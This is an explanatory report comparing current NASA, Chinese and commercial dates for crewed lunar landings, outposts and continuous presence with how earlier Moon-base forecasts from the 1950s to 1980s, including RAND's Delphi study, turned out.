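# When people will work on the Moon: the forecasts and the record of past spaceflight dates

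## What counts as working on the Moon, and what an announced date means

People have landed on the Moon six times, all between 1969 and 1972 in the Apollo programme run by NASA, the United States' space agency. The crews stayed for a few days at most. Nobody has stood on the Moon since Apollo 17 left in December 1972 (O'Callaghan, 2026, *The race to establish the first Moon base is on*).

NASA, China's space agency and some companies talk of people living and working on the Moon in the 2030s. NASA's *Moon Base* (2026), a public outline of the agency's plan, calls the phase that starts in 2032 "Live and Work on the Moon". Such dates are hard to judge because "work" can mean three days of collecting rocks or a permanent staff, and a date can be an instruction, the earliest possible date, a hope or an estimate.

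### Four milestones

The least demanding milestone is a crewed landing, in which people reach the lunar surface and return, however long they stay. Next come repeated short stays, in which each crew spends days or weeks living in its own lander or in whatever it has brought along. An outpost is equipment on the surface that successive crews live in. Continuous presence means at least one person is on the Moon at all times, with crews relieving each other. The model for it is the International Space Station, where NASA has kept people for 25 years, according to Astronomy's *NASA's $30B plan to build a Moon base*.

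Short stays and an outpost are hard to tell apart in practice. In the middle phase of its plan, NASA wants to land crews twice a year, for weeks or possibly months, at sites that already have some power and communications equipment. A site counts as an outpost when a second crew moves into the same habitat, but a shared power plant alone is not enough.

NASA's *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026) puts the steps in much the same order: a first crewed mission, then crewed missions every six months, then a continuous crew. NASA expects to land about 4,000 kilograms of payload in the first phase of the plan, 60,000 in the second and 150,000 in the third. The number of landings rises only from 21 to 24 to 28, so the average delivery has to grow from roughly 190 kilograms to more than five tonnes. An agency could therefore complete the early flights on time and still be years from having the cargo landers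 that a permanent crew needs.

Suppose somebody in 1965 had predicted a crewed landing by 1970 and a permanently staffed base by 1980. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, so the landing forecast would have been right, but the base forecast would have been wrong, and there is still no such base today. Had the same person written only that "people will be working on the Moon by 1975", a judge would have had to accept the forecast because the Apollo crews drilled, dug and set out instruments, even though the base the forecaster had in mind was never built.

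### What each milestone needs

A crewed landing needs all of these systems at the same time, except refuelling, which only some designs use:

- A heavy rocket sends the crew and the lander towards the Moon; NASA's is the Space Launch System, and China is developing the Long March 10.
- A crew capsule carries people between Earth and lunar orbit and brings them home; China's Mengzhou has room for three, as David (2026) reports in *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030*.
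- A crewed lander takes people from lunar orbit to the surface and back up again, the job of what NASA calls the Human Landing System.
- Refuelling in orbit lets a lander too heavy to leave Earth with full tanks take on propellant from other spacecraft before it departs.
- Spacesuits, each a pressurised garment with a life-support backpack, allow the crew to work outside.

The national plans differ most in refuelling. SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship vehicle, must take on propellant from other Starships in low Earth orbit before it can meet the crew near the Moon, according to *NASA* (2026), the yearly review of the agency's large projects by Congress's audit office, the US Government Accountability Office. Scientific American puts the number of tanker flights at about a dozen. The Chinese mission that Fan and Li (2026) describe in *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*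 needs no refuelling. One rocket launches the lander and another launches the capsule, and the two dock in lunar orbit. A forecaster therefore can't infer anything about China's date from a delay to SpaceX's tankers.

Repeated short stays need the same systems again, ready to fly every few months. An outpost adds two more:

- Surface power has to last through long periods of darkness, since near the lunar south pole the Sun stays low on the horizon and casts long shadows.
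- A habitat gives the crew a pressurised place to live for a month or more, and it has to run unattended between visits.

Continuous presence also requires regular resupply, because food, water, gases and spare parts must reach the crew before the last delivery runs out. If a cargo ship is lost, a programme of short visits can postpone the next crew, but people already living on the surface may have to evacuate, which would end the continuous presence.

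### Five kinds of date

Governments set political targets to direct money and effort. In December 2025 the executive order *Ensuring American Space Superiority* made it US policy to return Americans to the Moon by 2028 and to establish "initial elements of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030". The order contains no estimate of how likely either is, and it applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning Congress has to provide the money. A power unit and a radio mast might count as "initial elements", so the government could declare the 2030 target met with nobody living on the Moon.

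A "no earlier than" date is a lower limit. Good Morning America reported that NASA hoped to launch the first cargo lander of its base plan, built by Blue Origin, no earlier than fall 2026. A launch in 2029 would be consistent with that. Readers still tend to take such a date as a prediction, and the qualifier is easily lost in reporting. *NASA faces potential delays for Artemis 3 lunar landing mission* (Space Explored, 2024) gave the date of the first landing of Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, as "no earlier than September 2026". At about the same time, SpaceNews gave the date as September 2026, without the qualifier.

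The baseline date is more formal. When a NASA project that will cost more than $250 million over its lifetime moves from design into development, the agency commits to a cost and a date, and it answers to Congress and the White House budget office for both. NASA's *Funding Agency Baseline Commitment and Management Agreement Guidance* (2025) sets the normal standard at a 70% "joint confidence level", which means the project has a 70% chance of meeting both its budget and its date, according to an analysis that combines its costs, schedule and risks. Project managers work to a tighter internal agreement, which should normally have at least a 50% chance of being met, and headquarters can hold the difference in reserve. NASA may approve a baseline below 70% if it records the reasons.

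An announced date is the one an agency or company has stated in public for an event, and it can be far from the baseline date. In December 2023 NASA gave SpaceX's lander a baseline of February 2028, at 70% confidence, but continued to announce a landing in September 2026. SpaceNews inferred that, by NASA's own analysis, the lander had a nearly one-in-three chance of being at least a year and a half late. NASA replied that the 70% level was "a conservative approach that assumes broad risk realization".

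There is something to that reply. The 70% covers cost and schedule jointly, so the chance of meeting the date alone, at whatever cost, must be at least 70% and is probably higher. On the other hand, NASA tied the baseline to a review of the lander in lunar orbit, before any crew boards it, and left out the rocket, the capsule and the spacesuits. If the lander and the suits each had a 70% chance of being ready by a certain month, and neither depended on the other, the chance of having both would be 49%. A baseline for one part of a mission is therefore a poor guide to the date of the mission. (NASA has since changed its landing plans and put this baseline under review.)

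Companies also announce aspirations. In February 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company had "shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon". Even with a target year, this statement of direction would leave open how many people make a city and what would count as failure.

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, for example a 60% chance that a crew lands before the end of 2030. An auditor, a crowd of amateurs or the agency itself can make one.

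### Comparing a date with what happened

Only a forecast that states a probability can be scored directly. Once the deadline has passed, the event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, a common penalty, is the square of the difference between that number and the stated probability. The forecaster who gave 60% gets a penalty of 0.16 if the crew lands in time and 0.36 if it does not. For someone who gave 95%, the penalties are 0.0025 and 0.90. Over many forecasts, people whose confidence matches their results tend to have lower average scores.

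A political target can't be scored with the formula because it doesn't include a probability. If a landing due in 2028 happens in 2029, the target was missed, but nobody can tell whether the government had privately put the chance of meeting it at 90% or 20%. "No earlier than" dates and aspirations also lack probabilities. A baseline published with a 70% confidence level can be scored, but only for the milestone that NASA attached to it.

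All the dated statements do allow a measurement of slip, which is the time between an earlier stated date for an event and a later stated or actual date. The event need not have happened yet. NASA once announced the landing for September 2026 and now gives early 2028, so the slip is already about a year and a half.

A delay should be measured between dates for the same event, which may not keep the same mission name. In 2026 NASA changed Artemis III from the first landing mission to a docking test in Earth orbit in 2027, and gave the first landing to Artemis IV. Tracking Artemis III by name would therefore show a short delay to a flight that no longer goes to the Moon. The starting date matters too, because NASA sometimes replaces a baseline that a project can no longer meet, and a delay measured from the revised baseline will nearly always look shorter than the project's full delay. NASA's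 quiet supersonic aircraft, the Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, first flew in October 2025, a year after its revised baseline but more than three and a half years after its original one.

One project's delay is weak evidence of how late the next will be. A forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to forecast from, and a base rate, which is how often, or how late, an outcome occurred in that class. GAO lists four large NASA projects that finished development during its latest review. A probe that maps the edge of the solar system launched three months ahead of its baseline. A radar satellite built with India was about 34 months behind its original date, the Orion crew capsule about 36, and the supersonic aircraft about 45. Three of the four were late, and the median slip across all four was about 35 months.

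Suppose the engineers on a new project list the remaining tasks, estimate how long each will take, add some reserve and arrive at a baseline of June 2030. This is the inside view, a forecast based on the plan and details of the project itself. The outside view is a forecast based on how similar projects turned out. Based on these four projects, the outside view gives the new one about a one-in-four chance of being on time and a middle estimate of spring 2033. Inside views usually give earlier dates than outside views, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy.

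Auditors make the same comparison with real projects. When NASA still planned its landing for December 2025, GAO noted that NASA had allowed 79 months to develop the lander, 13 fewer than its large projects take on average. The plan thus assumed that a crewed lander would take less time to develop than the average large NASA project, even though most of those projects carry no crew.

Four cases are far too few for a serious estimate, and a radar satellite may have little in common with a Moon lander. Keeping only spacecraft that carry people would leave just Orion. A wider class would include more cases, but less similar ones, and no formula determines how wide it should be. Any average of slips also leaves out cancelled projects, because they never reach a finishing date. Yet a cancelled habitat counts as a failure, as a late one does, when the question is whether people will be living on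 the Moon by a given year.

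## The dates that agencies and companies now give

The United States and China are both building spacecraft to land people on the Moon, and both expect a landing around the end of this decade. Their dates for a base, and for people living in it, are less definite. Company founders give the most ambitious dates, usually with the fewest details.

### The first American landing

The December 2025 executive order set the goal of a return to the Moon "by 2028". NASA plans no landing before that year, though the phrase, read strictly, could mean before 2028 begins. Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026), which covers the agency's update of 23 October, gives the deadline as "the end of 2028". At that update, Jared Isaacman, who became head of NASA on the day of the order, acknowledged a range of challenges.

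NASA's schedule is tighter than the president's deadline. In its February 2026 revision of Artemis, NASA planned at least one landing a year from 2028 on. According to jatan.space's *Everything you should know and track about NASA’s Apollo-style Artemis rejig*, NASA hoped to land Artemis IV in early 2028 and to bring the next landing, Artemis V, forward from 2030 to late 2028. Artemis IV could slip by eight months and still meet the president's deadline.

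Isaacman wants SpaceX and Blue Origin, the two companies building landers, each to put astronauts on the Moon in 2028, according to Smith's *China Plans "Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous" to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (2026). NASA's announcement of 23 October, Beckinger's *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (2026), also refers to "missions" in the plural. NASA will not choose which company goes first until tests make one lander the obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

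Both landers depend on the Artemis III docking test in 2027. After that, their routes differ. Blue Origin's lander, Blue Moon MK2, is to launch on the company's New Glenn rocket and travel by itself to lunar orbit, where Orion will meet it. SpaceX's Starship will now dock with Orion in Earth orbit and push it to the Moon, Smith writes, instead of meeting it near the Moon as earlier planned. With either lander, two of the four astronauts will go down to the surface.

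President Trump has a plain interest in the date, since a landing in 2028 would fall within his second term, as Free Malaysia Today's *Trump urges 2028 astronaut moon landing in sweeping space policy order* (2025) points out. The 2024 target he set in 2019 would also have fallen during his presidency had he won re-election in 2020. The official justification is rivalry; the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Launches a New Age of American Space Achievement* (2025), describes a time when "our adversaries are challenging American space leadership".

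Isaacman uses the same rivalry to argue for changes inside NASA. In prepared remarks that Cowing published as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (2026), he said China would soon have what it needs to land astronauts "in the next three years". He promised to stop accommodating "the lobby of suppliers" and to put engineering ahead of process. He also said that NASA once went from the splashdown of Apollo 7 to the landing of Apollo 11 in nine months. A Chinese landing by October 2029 makes his case more urgent than one in 2035 would, so he benefits from an early estimate of the Chinese date.

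### The Chinese landing

China has said since 2023 that it aims to land people on the Moon before 2030. Wang Xiang, chief designer of its lunar programme, explained the mission at a symposium in Beijing on 31 October 2026. Fan and Li report that two of the three crew members are to land and carry out scientific work. On 24 November Zhang Jingbo, a spokesman for the China Manned Space Agency, said the programme was advancing steadily towards its goals. Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026) gives the target as "by 2030".

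"Before 2030" means by 31 December 2029, but many readers would take "by 2030" to include all of 2030. The difference matters because Wang has scheduled tests into 2029. A slide from his talk lists an uncrewed flight of the Mengzhou capsule in Earth orbit in 2027, an uncrewed landing by the Lanyue lander in 2028, and a rehearsal of the entire mission, with two rockets and a landing, in 2029. Smith places the crewed landing after these, in 2030. If China means to land before 2030, the rehearsal and the real mission both have to fit into 2029. Anyone who wants to score the Chinese date would need to choose one deadline now, because a landing in March 2030 would be on time only if "by 2030" includes that year.

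Xinhua lists the nearer steps as joint exercises at the Wenchang launch site with Mengzhou and the Long March-10A, the smaller version of its rocket, and then a test flight of the Long March-10. China apparently plans no crewed rehearsals, so its first crew to reach the Moon would also try to land. NASA flew four crewed Apollo missions before its first landing.

The Chinese agency has repeated its date for three years and has more to gain from keeping it than from naming an earlier one. If the Americans are delayed, a Chinese landing in 2029 could still be the first crewed landing since 1972.

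### NASA's Moon base

Besides the "initial elements" of an outpost, the executive order calls for a nuclear reactor for the lunar surface, "ready for launch by 2030". A finished reactor that was still on Earth would satisfy that wording.

Trump's order set the target years before NASA announced its plan for a Moon base. The White House gave NASA and the budget office 90 days to work out how to meet the order's goals "within available funding", and NASA presented the plan on 24 March 2026, 96 days after Trump signed the order. NASA says the initiatives it announced that day are designed to achieve the president's space policy. The dates of the early phases are therefore hard to treat as an independent engineering estimate.

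The plan has three phases, each budgeted at about $10 billion, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). The first two account for the $20 billion over seven years that Astronomy reported in March.

The access and experiments phase of the base plan runs until 2029. Small robotic landers are to deliver scientific instruments, rovers and "Moon drones", which hop up to 50 kilometres on small rockets because there is no air to fly in. NASA has hired Astrolab and Lunar Outpost to develop rovers for astronauts, and Blue Origin to deliver them. It has also chosen Astrobotic, Firefly Aerospace and Intuitive Machines to land four more missions in late 2028, around the time it hopes to land its second crew. The base plan needs only one crewed landing by the end of 2028, so a delay to the second would not by itself hold up this phase.

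**From 2029 to 2032**, the first infrastructure is due to go up: solar panels, small generators that run on the heat of radioactive decay, and communications towers. Japan's space agency, JAXA, is due to supply a pressurised rover in which two people can live while they travel. From Artemis VI onwards, NASA wants at least two companies to provide launches so that it can keep up a landing every six months.

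NASA plans to build a permanent outpost starting in 2032. Cargo landers that can each carry eight tonnes would deliver several habitats with more advanced life support. NASA also wants to extract oxygen and hydrogen from the lunar soil and make building material from it.

In March, NASASpaceflight reported that the last phase would run from 2033 to 2036. By May, NASA's page listed a start in 2032 and no final year. The different start years may be two ways of writing the same boundary, but the page no longer shows when NASA expects to finish.

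News reports often give firmer dates than NASA does. ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026) gives the aim as a permanent human presence "by 2032", and Astronomy also wrote in May of a permanent base by that year. But NASA writes that it "will begin assembling a permanent lunar outpost" in the phase beginning in 2032. Assembling the International Space Station took more than a decade, so assembly can end many years after it begins. Dezeen's headline, *NASA says “living and working on the moon will become reality” after 2032*, is closer to NASA's text.

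An outpost in the sense used here might exist before then, since the Japanese rover would qualify if one crew lived in it for a few weeks and the next crew then moved in. NASA could reach that point during the second phase without putting up any buildings.

NASA gives no year for continuous presence and places it only in the third phase, which is open-ended. NASA's phrase "routine crew rotations and continuous surface activity", quoted by Dezeen, is an even weaker commitment, because rovers could keep up the activity between crews.

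The supplies alone make continuous presence a much larger undertaking than a visit. NASASpaceflight reports that four people need roughly eight tonnes of cargo and consumables for 28 days. At that rate they would use about 104 tonnes in a year, and the 150 tonnes of payload planned for the whole third phase would last them 17 months, with nothing left for habitats. This estimate is too pessimistic, because later crews could reuse some of the equipment and the plan includes "routine logistics" on top of the 150 tonnes. But a permanent crew would still need far better recycling, regular extra supply landings, or both.

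Much of the equipment for the earlier phases has yet to be assigned or built. NASA's list of gaps to close in phase one includes generating and storing power, moving water and gases into a habitat, and keeping people alive on the surface for a month or more. For power, it wants a demonstration of a five-kilowatt system that can survive at least 120 hours of darkness. Most of the Moon is dark for about 14 days at a time, so a system that only just met this target would be useful mainly at well-lit sites near the pole.

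Early dates help NASA attract suppliers. The agency calls its lists of missing technology "demand signals" to industry, and a company is more likely to invest in a cargo lander if it expects customers in 2029 than in 2040. The base also gives NASA a use for the money and staff of Gateway, its planned space station in lunar orbit, which it has paused.

### The research station of China and Russia, and other countries' plans

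China and Russia lead the International Lunar Research Station project. In September 2024 Wu Weiren, then chief designer of China's lunar exploration programme, gave 2035 as the date for a basic station near the south pole and 2050 for an expanded one. Neither is a date for continuous human presence. The partners have described a station that can run for long periods without people, so they could complete the basic version with robots and leave it unoccupied.

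In December 2025 Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, said it planned to build a power plant on the Moon by 2036, partly to supply its joint station with China. Russia has not landed a probe on the Moon since the Soviet era, and the project offers it a place in a programme that China is largely paying for and launching. Isaacman cites the partnership as a reason for the United States to move quickly.

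In October 2023 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the country's space agency to aim to send the first Indian to the Moon by 2040. This is a political target like the American one, but Modi is unlikely to still be in office in 2040.

Japan and Europe have no crewed lander and depend on NASA for transport, so any delay to Artemis also delays their astronauts. Under an agreement of April 2024, Japan provides the pressurised rover and NASA provides two flights to the surface for Japanese astronauts. The two governments did not set a year for the flights. Europe builds the service module that powers Orion, as well as a habitation module for Gateway, which NASA may now redirect to the surface.

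### What companies predict

In February 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX had turned to building a city on the Moon and said it could potentially be done in less than ten years. That would be by early 2036, about when the March version of NASA's plan ended its third phase with a handful of people in several habitats. Musk said the Moon would be quicker than Mars, which he had promoted as the destination for most of the company's history. A date within ten years helps SpaceX with investors and recruits, and makes Starship look like the natural vehicle for a base while NASA is still comparing it with Blue Origin's lander.

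Blue Origin's near-term dates for people on the Moon are those of the Artemis program. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted at a conference in Turin in October 2025 that millions of people would be living in space within a couple of decades, mostly because they wanted to. He also said that sending robots to work on the lunar surface would be much cheaper than sending people. If he is right about the robots, a busy mining site on the Moon might have no human staff.

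Companies that hope to sell lunar fuel and power are more cautious about giving dates. In Smithsonian Magazine's *What Lies Beyond Artemis 2?*, John Thornton, who runs Astrobotic, called rocket fuel from lunar ice a "fundamental game changer". Making it would mean splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen. He gave no date for this and called it a "very difficult, challenging problem", because the machinery would have to work in craters as cold as −334°F (about −200°C). Will Coogan, chief engineer of Firefly's Blue Ghost lander, likewise called the Moon a "potential source of resources". Their companies already earn money by delivering NASA's instruments and don't need a crewed base by a given year, though a larger base would mean more deliveries.

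In January 2026, the start-up GRU Space began taking reservations for a lunar hotel that it wants to open in 2032, with deposits of $250,000 or more. The company has a commercial reason to give an early date, since few customers would pay a deposit for a room that was decades away.

### Independent specialists and the limits of lunar water

Specialists outside the agencies and companies mostly comment on the official dates and seldom offer their own. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the 2028 and 2030 deadlines "tight". *Astronomy* describes the base schedule as optimistic. In *Artemis Rewritten*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Chandra (2026) asks whether the United States can still beat China, starting from NASA's 2028 target.

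Robert Braun, who heads space exploration at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, expects much to be done in the next five years to prepare the Moon as a base, Smithsonian Magazine reports. A few successful robotic landings would be enough to fulfil this modest forecast. In O'Callaghan's article, Anastasia Prosina, a consultant on space habitats, points out that nobody has ever made a long stay on another celestial body, and Quentin Parker, an astrophysicist at the University of Hong Kong, says "everything is going well" with China's rocket. Neither gives a year for a permanent crew.

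Jim Bridenstine, who led NASA until January 2021, came close to giving odds in September 2025. He told a Senate committee that the United States was highly unlikely to land before China's planned date unless something changed, but he gave no percentage. NASA has since changed much of its plan, including the order of its missions, so his statement may not apply to the present one.

A study published in *Frontiers in Space Technologies* in September 2026 considers how water supply affects the future of lunar settlement. The publisher's summary, *No cities on the Moon* (2026), reports that there isn't enough water for cities. Ice at the poles had encouraged speculation about cities and industrial districts. Euronews' *There won’t be any cities on the moon any time soon* (2026) calls the study bad news for "permanent colonisation".

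That conclusion limits how many people could live on the Moon, but has little bearing on when the first few could. Suppose a settlement recycles most of its water but loses one tonne per resident each year, and can mine 500 tonnes of ice a year. It can then replace the losses of 500 residents, and any more residents would depend on water from Earth. Farming and industry would increase the losses, and ice made into rocket fuel can't be recovered once a spacecraft burns it. A first crew of four is not limited in this way, because it can bring its water. NASA intends to deliver water and other supplies, and wants to use phase one to demonstrate moving water into a habitat.

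So the study matters far more for Musk's city than for NASA's outpost. Even if the polar craters held no usable ice, NASA could keep a small crew on the Moon in the 2030s by flying more cargo.

### The dates side by side

The table puts the dates in order of milestone.

| Who | Milestone | Date | Kind of date | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Crewed landing | By 2028 | Political target | Congress provides the money; NASA has a lander ready for a crew |
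| NASA | Crewed landing (Artemis IV) | 2028, early in the year if possible | Announced date | Docking test in Earth orbit in 2027; lander and spacesuits ready |
| NASA | Second crewed landing (Artemis V) | Late 2028 | Aspiration | Artemis IV succeeds; another lander, rocket and capsule are ready within months |
| China | Crewed landing | "Before 2030" or "by 2030" | Announced date | Uncrewed test flights in 2027, 2028 and 2029 |
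| India | Crewed landing | By 2040 | Political target | Crewed flights in Earth orbit; a heavy rocket and a lander |
| NASA | Repeated short stays | Twice a year from 2029 | Announced date | A first landing; launches from at least two companies |
| White House | "Initial elements" of an outpost | By 2030 | Political target | Cargo landers deliver the first equipment |
| White House | Reactor ready for launch | By 2030 | Political target | Engineers design, build and test it on Earth |
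| NASA | Outpost, start of assembly | 2032 | Announced date | Eight-tonne cargo landers, habitats and surface power |
| GRU Space | Hotel | 2032 | Aspiration | Funding, cargo delivery and a passenger service to the Moon |
| China and Russia | Basic research station, possibly without a crew | 2035 | Announced date | Robotic landings near the south pole; surface power |
| NASA | Continuous presence | 2032 or later, no year given | Aspiration | A working outpost; regular resupply and crew changes |
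| Musk, SpaceX | "Self-growing city" | Before early 2036 | Aspiration | Routine Starship landings; continuous presence; large local supplies of water and materials |

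## Expert predictions of Moon bases from the 1950s to the 1980s

In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers and scientists expected Moon bases in the 1960s, 1970s or 1980s. Those dates have passed, so their forecasts can be checked, while a forecast that people will be living on the Moon in 2035 cannot be checked yet. The most useful of the old forecasts comes from the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. Almost five years before Apollo 11, RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) collected experts' dates for a crewed Moon landing, two kinds of Moon base and a landing on Mars.

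### The Delphi method

RAND's researchers wanted the judgment of several experts without the drawbacks of a meeting. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) explains that in a meeting the loudest person may win the argument, and people are reluctant to abandon an opinion they have stated in front of their peers. The Delphi method replaces the meeting with a series of questionnaires, which each expert answers alone, without knowing who else is taking part. After each round, the researchers summarise the answers, send the experts the summary with the reasons for unusually early or late dates, and invite everyone to reconsider.

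RAND's space panel began by suggesting developments that might happen within 50 years. In the second round, its members marked the period in which they expected each one. In later questionnaires, they gave the years by which they thought each development still in dispute had a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. Gordon and Helmer reported the median and quartiles of the 50% years. A quarter of the experts gave a date before the lower quartile, and a quarter gave one after the upper quartile.

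When RAND repeated a question, the answers usually moved closer together. On the space panel, the range between the quartiles typically shrank to 63% of its original width. This convergence is weak evidence of accuracy. Dalkey's *Long Range Forecasting Methodology* (1967) describes a test in which 23 people answered 20 factual questions with feedback between rounds. A control group of 11 reconsidered their answers without feedback, and their second answers were just as accurate as the feedback group's. For long-range forecasts, which could not yet be checked, Dalkey could report only that opinions converge.

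Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire on one of six subjects. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The 82 included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 12 economists and five writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part, as did William Pickering, who ran NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

The space panel was much smaller, returning 18, 10, 15 and 18 questionnaires in the four rounds. Judging by the participation figures, it had 29 members in all, including volunteers from other panels. Only six answered every round, and 13 answered just one. Time's *The Futurists* nevertheless reported that 82 scientists agreed there would be a permanent lunar base long before 2000.

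### What the space panel expected

The panel's questions about the Moon were unusually precise for their time. The panel defined a "temporary lunar base" as two men staying for one month and a "permanent base" as ten men staying indefinitely, so a judge in 2026 can tell whether each has existed.

Gordon and Helmer ranked 48 space developments by their panel's median forecast date. The crewed Moon landing ranks between a global system of communications satellites (1968) and the inspection of satellites by astronauts (1970). Their summary of the world in 1984 includes a permanent lunar base, which ranks after a temporary one. The summary does not include a Mars landing, which ranks ahead of making rocket propellant on the Moon (1990).

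| Event | Median forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed landing and return | 1968–1970 | Apollo 11, July 1969 | Right, to within about a year |
| Temporary lunar base: two people, one month | By 1984 | Longest stay just over three days | Not done; at least 42 years overdue |
| Permanent lunar base: ten people, indefinite stay | By 1984 | No base | Not done; at least 42 years overdue |
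| Crewed Mars landing and return | 1984–1990 | No crew has left for Mars | Not done; at least 36 years overdue |
| Making propellant and raw materials on the Moon | 1990 | No production | Not done; 36 years overdue |

The experts' range of dates was also too narrow. For events they expected within about 15 years, the quartiles were close together. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. For later events, the gap between the quartiles across the panels was on average about as long as the time until the median date, with a third of it before the median and two thirds after. A median of 1984, 20 years ahead, would typically have quartiles of about 1977 and 1997. For lunar propellant, the actual quartiles were 1980 and 2020, and even the later date has passed.

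The experts' 90% dates were typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% dates. If the permanent base followed that pattern, the typical expert gave it an even chance by 1984 and a 90% chance by 2000. There was no base by 2000, so the Brier penalty for that second forecast is 0.81. It would have been 0.01 if the base had been there.

Some members of the panel did better. In the last round, a minority thought nobody would make propellant on the Moon for 50 to 75 years, if ever, because sending the machinery there would be prohibitively expensive. That meant 2014 at the earliest, and nobody has done it yet. A minority also thought a permanent base on Mars was at least 50 years away because the logistics would be difficult. In 1964 Science News also reported the view that a Mars landing within 30-odd years was unrealistic without an unforeseen breakthrough in launching or propelling giant loads.

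One objection to the study was that its emphasis on medians worked against a lone forecaster who might turn out to be right. Gordon and Helmer partly accepted this, and wrote that they should have pressed the minority harder for its reasons and let the other forecasters criticise those reasons.

### Money for the landing, none for the base

In 1964 NASA was already building the hardware for a landing, and President Kennedy had set the end of the decade as the deadline. The panel could take its landing date largely from that programme, but it had no similar programme to go on for a base. *From Mercury to Mars*, an article by Faget and Purser, two of NASA's leading engineers, lists the one-man Mercury capsule, the two-man Gemini and the Apollo landing mission as approved developments, and describes a lunar base, a space station and flights to other planets as under study.

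Much of the planning for a base did not address who would pay for it. In another RAND study, *A Program of Astronomy Research on the Moon and Its Logistics Implications*, Freeman, Moore and Schilling modelled the cargo needed for a lunar observatory and tentatively concluded that such a programme could be feasible in the 1970s and 1980s. But they took a long-term plan for a lunar base as given and added the observatory to it, so their conclusion depended on a government building the base.

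Gordon and Helmer asked their weapons panel to date each new weapon twice, once under existing policy and once with a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. When the members then had to give a single date that allowed for the chance of such a programme, their forecasts became about 30% less precise. The same method could have separated technical feasibility from funding in the space forecasts, but the published dates for space make no such distinction. An expert who gave 1982 for a Moon base might have meant that engineers could finish one by then, or that Congress would pay for it.

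A project without funding in 1964 could still go ahead later. The panel also expected a reusable, manoeuvrable spacecraft for use in orbit, and ranked it between the temporary and the permanent Moon base. President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in 1972, and it first reached orbit on 12 April 1981, as *Visions of Spaceflight* (2020) recounts. That was at most 11 years after the panel's median date. A forecaster in 1964 would have needed to guess which of several unfunded projects a later president would choose, and knowing about rockets would have helped little.

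*When will man return to Moon?*, a newspaper article from December 1972, reports that even as Apollo ended, optimistic observers saw only a temporary suspension of lunar exploration, but the suspension has now lasted 54 years.

### The Army, von Braun and the Space Task Group

The US Army proposed a Moon base before NASA put anyone in space. Its Project Horizon study of June 1959 found no known technical barrier to a crewed base and argued that the United States had to build the first one, for military and scientific reasons and for prestige. The Army wanted to land two men in the spring of 1965 and have 12 living in an outpost by November 1966, at a cost of about $6 billion. NASA made the first crewed landing four years after the Army's date, and 60 years after the outpost was due, no one has built it.

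Horizon was a bid for funding, as are some of the dates announced today. The Army had rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun, and was competing with the Air Force and NASA, the new civilian agency, for a role in space. It lost, and von Braun's team moved to NASA in 1960.

Von Braun's expectations changed with the money available. In *Collier's* magazine in 1952, he described an expedition of 50 people who would spend six weeks on the Moon. Two years later, he wrote in the same magazine that people would certainly go to Mars but would not be ready for a century or more. In August 1969, two weeks after the Apollo 11 crew came home, he presented a plan to land on Mars in August 1982, only 13 years later. Between those two forecasts for Mars, NASA had built a Moon rocket and its budget had multiplied.

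He presented that plan to the Space Task Group, which Nixon had set up under Vice President Spiro Agnew to decide what should follow Apollo. The group's report of September 1969 offered several programmes at different levels of spending. Depending on the pace, a base on the Moon's surface would have opened between 1978 and 1983. The fastest programme would have reached Mars in 1981, while the slowest had no set date for Mars. Nixon adopted none of these programmes and approved only the Shuttle from the group's main proposals.

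It would be unfair to count every one of those dates as a failed prediction, because the group said what NASA could do with a given amount of money, and NASA never received it. Readers who took 1980 as the expected date of a Moon base mistook one of the group's options for a forecast.

### From *The Year 2000* to the 1980s

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" in the last third of the century. One item combined permanently crewed satellites, lunar installations and interplanetary travel. The first crew moved into the International Space Station in November 2000, just before the period ended, but by then nobody had built a lunar installation or travelled to another planet. The item was therefore at most partly right.

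Kahn later used scenarios, which are harder to score. A scenario describes one possible future, so a date in it can pass without proving its author wrong. *Long-Term Prospects for Developments in Space* (Brown and Kahn, 1977) gave NASA a set of scenarios, and *Space Ventures and Society* (Brown, 1985) updated them.

Experts remained optimistic after the Apollo landings ended. In 1974, two years after the last landing, Neil Armstrong, the first person to walk on the Moon, predicted that by 2024 people would be living there in huge underground cities and crews would have flown to Mars.

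By the early 1980s the forecast dates had moved into the next century. A group at NASA's Johnson Space Center was studying a permanent lunar base as a goal for the first decade of the 2000s. In 1986 the National Commission on Space, which advised the president and Congress, proposed a return to the Moon by 2005 and a landing on Mars by 2015, as part of a programme for "exploring, prospecting, and settling the Solar System". The return is 21 years overdue, and the presidents who took up the same goals from 1989 on also missed their dates.

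Day's *Forever Mars* describes a failed prediction by the former astronaut trainee Brian O'Leary. His *Mars 1999*, published in 1987, previewed a joint American and Soviet mission to the moons of Mars. O'Leary made the engineering easier by leaving out the landing craft. Unusually, the prediction failed because the Soviet Union, which was to supply half of the expedition, ceased to exist in 1991.

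### How reviewers have scored long-range forecasts

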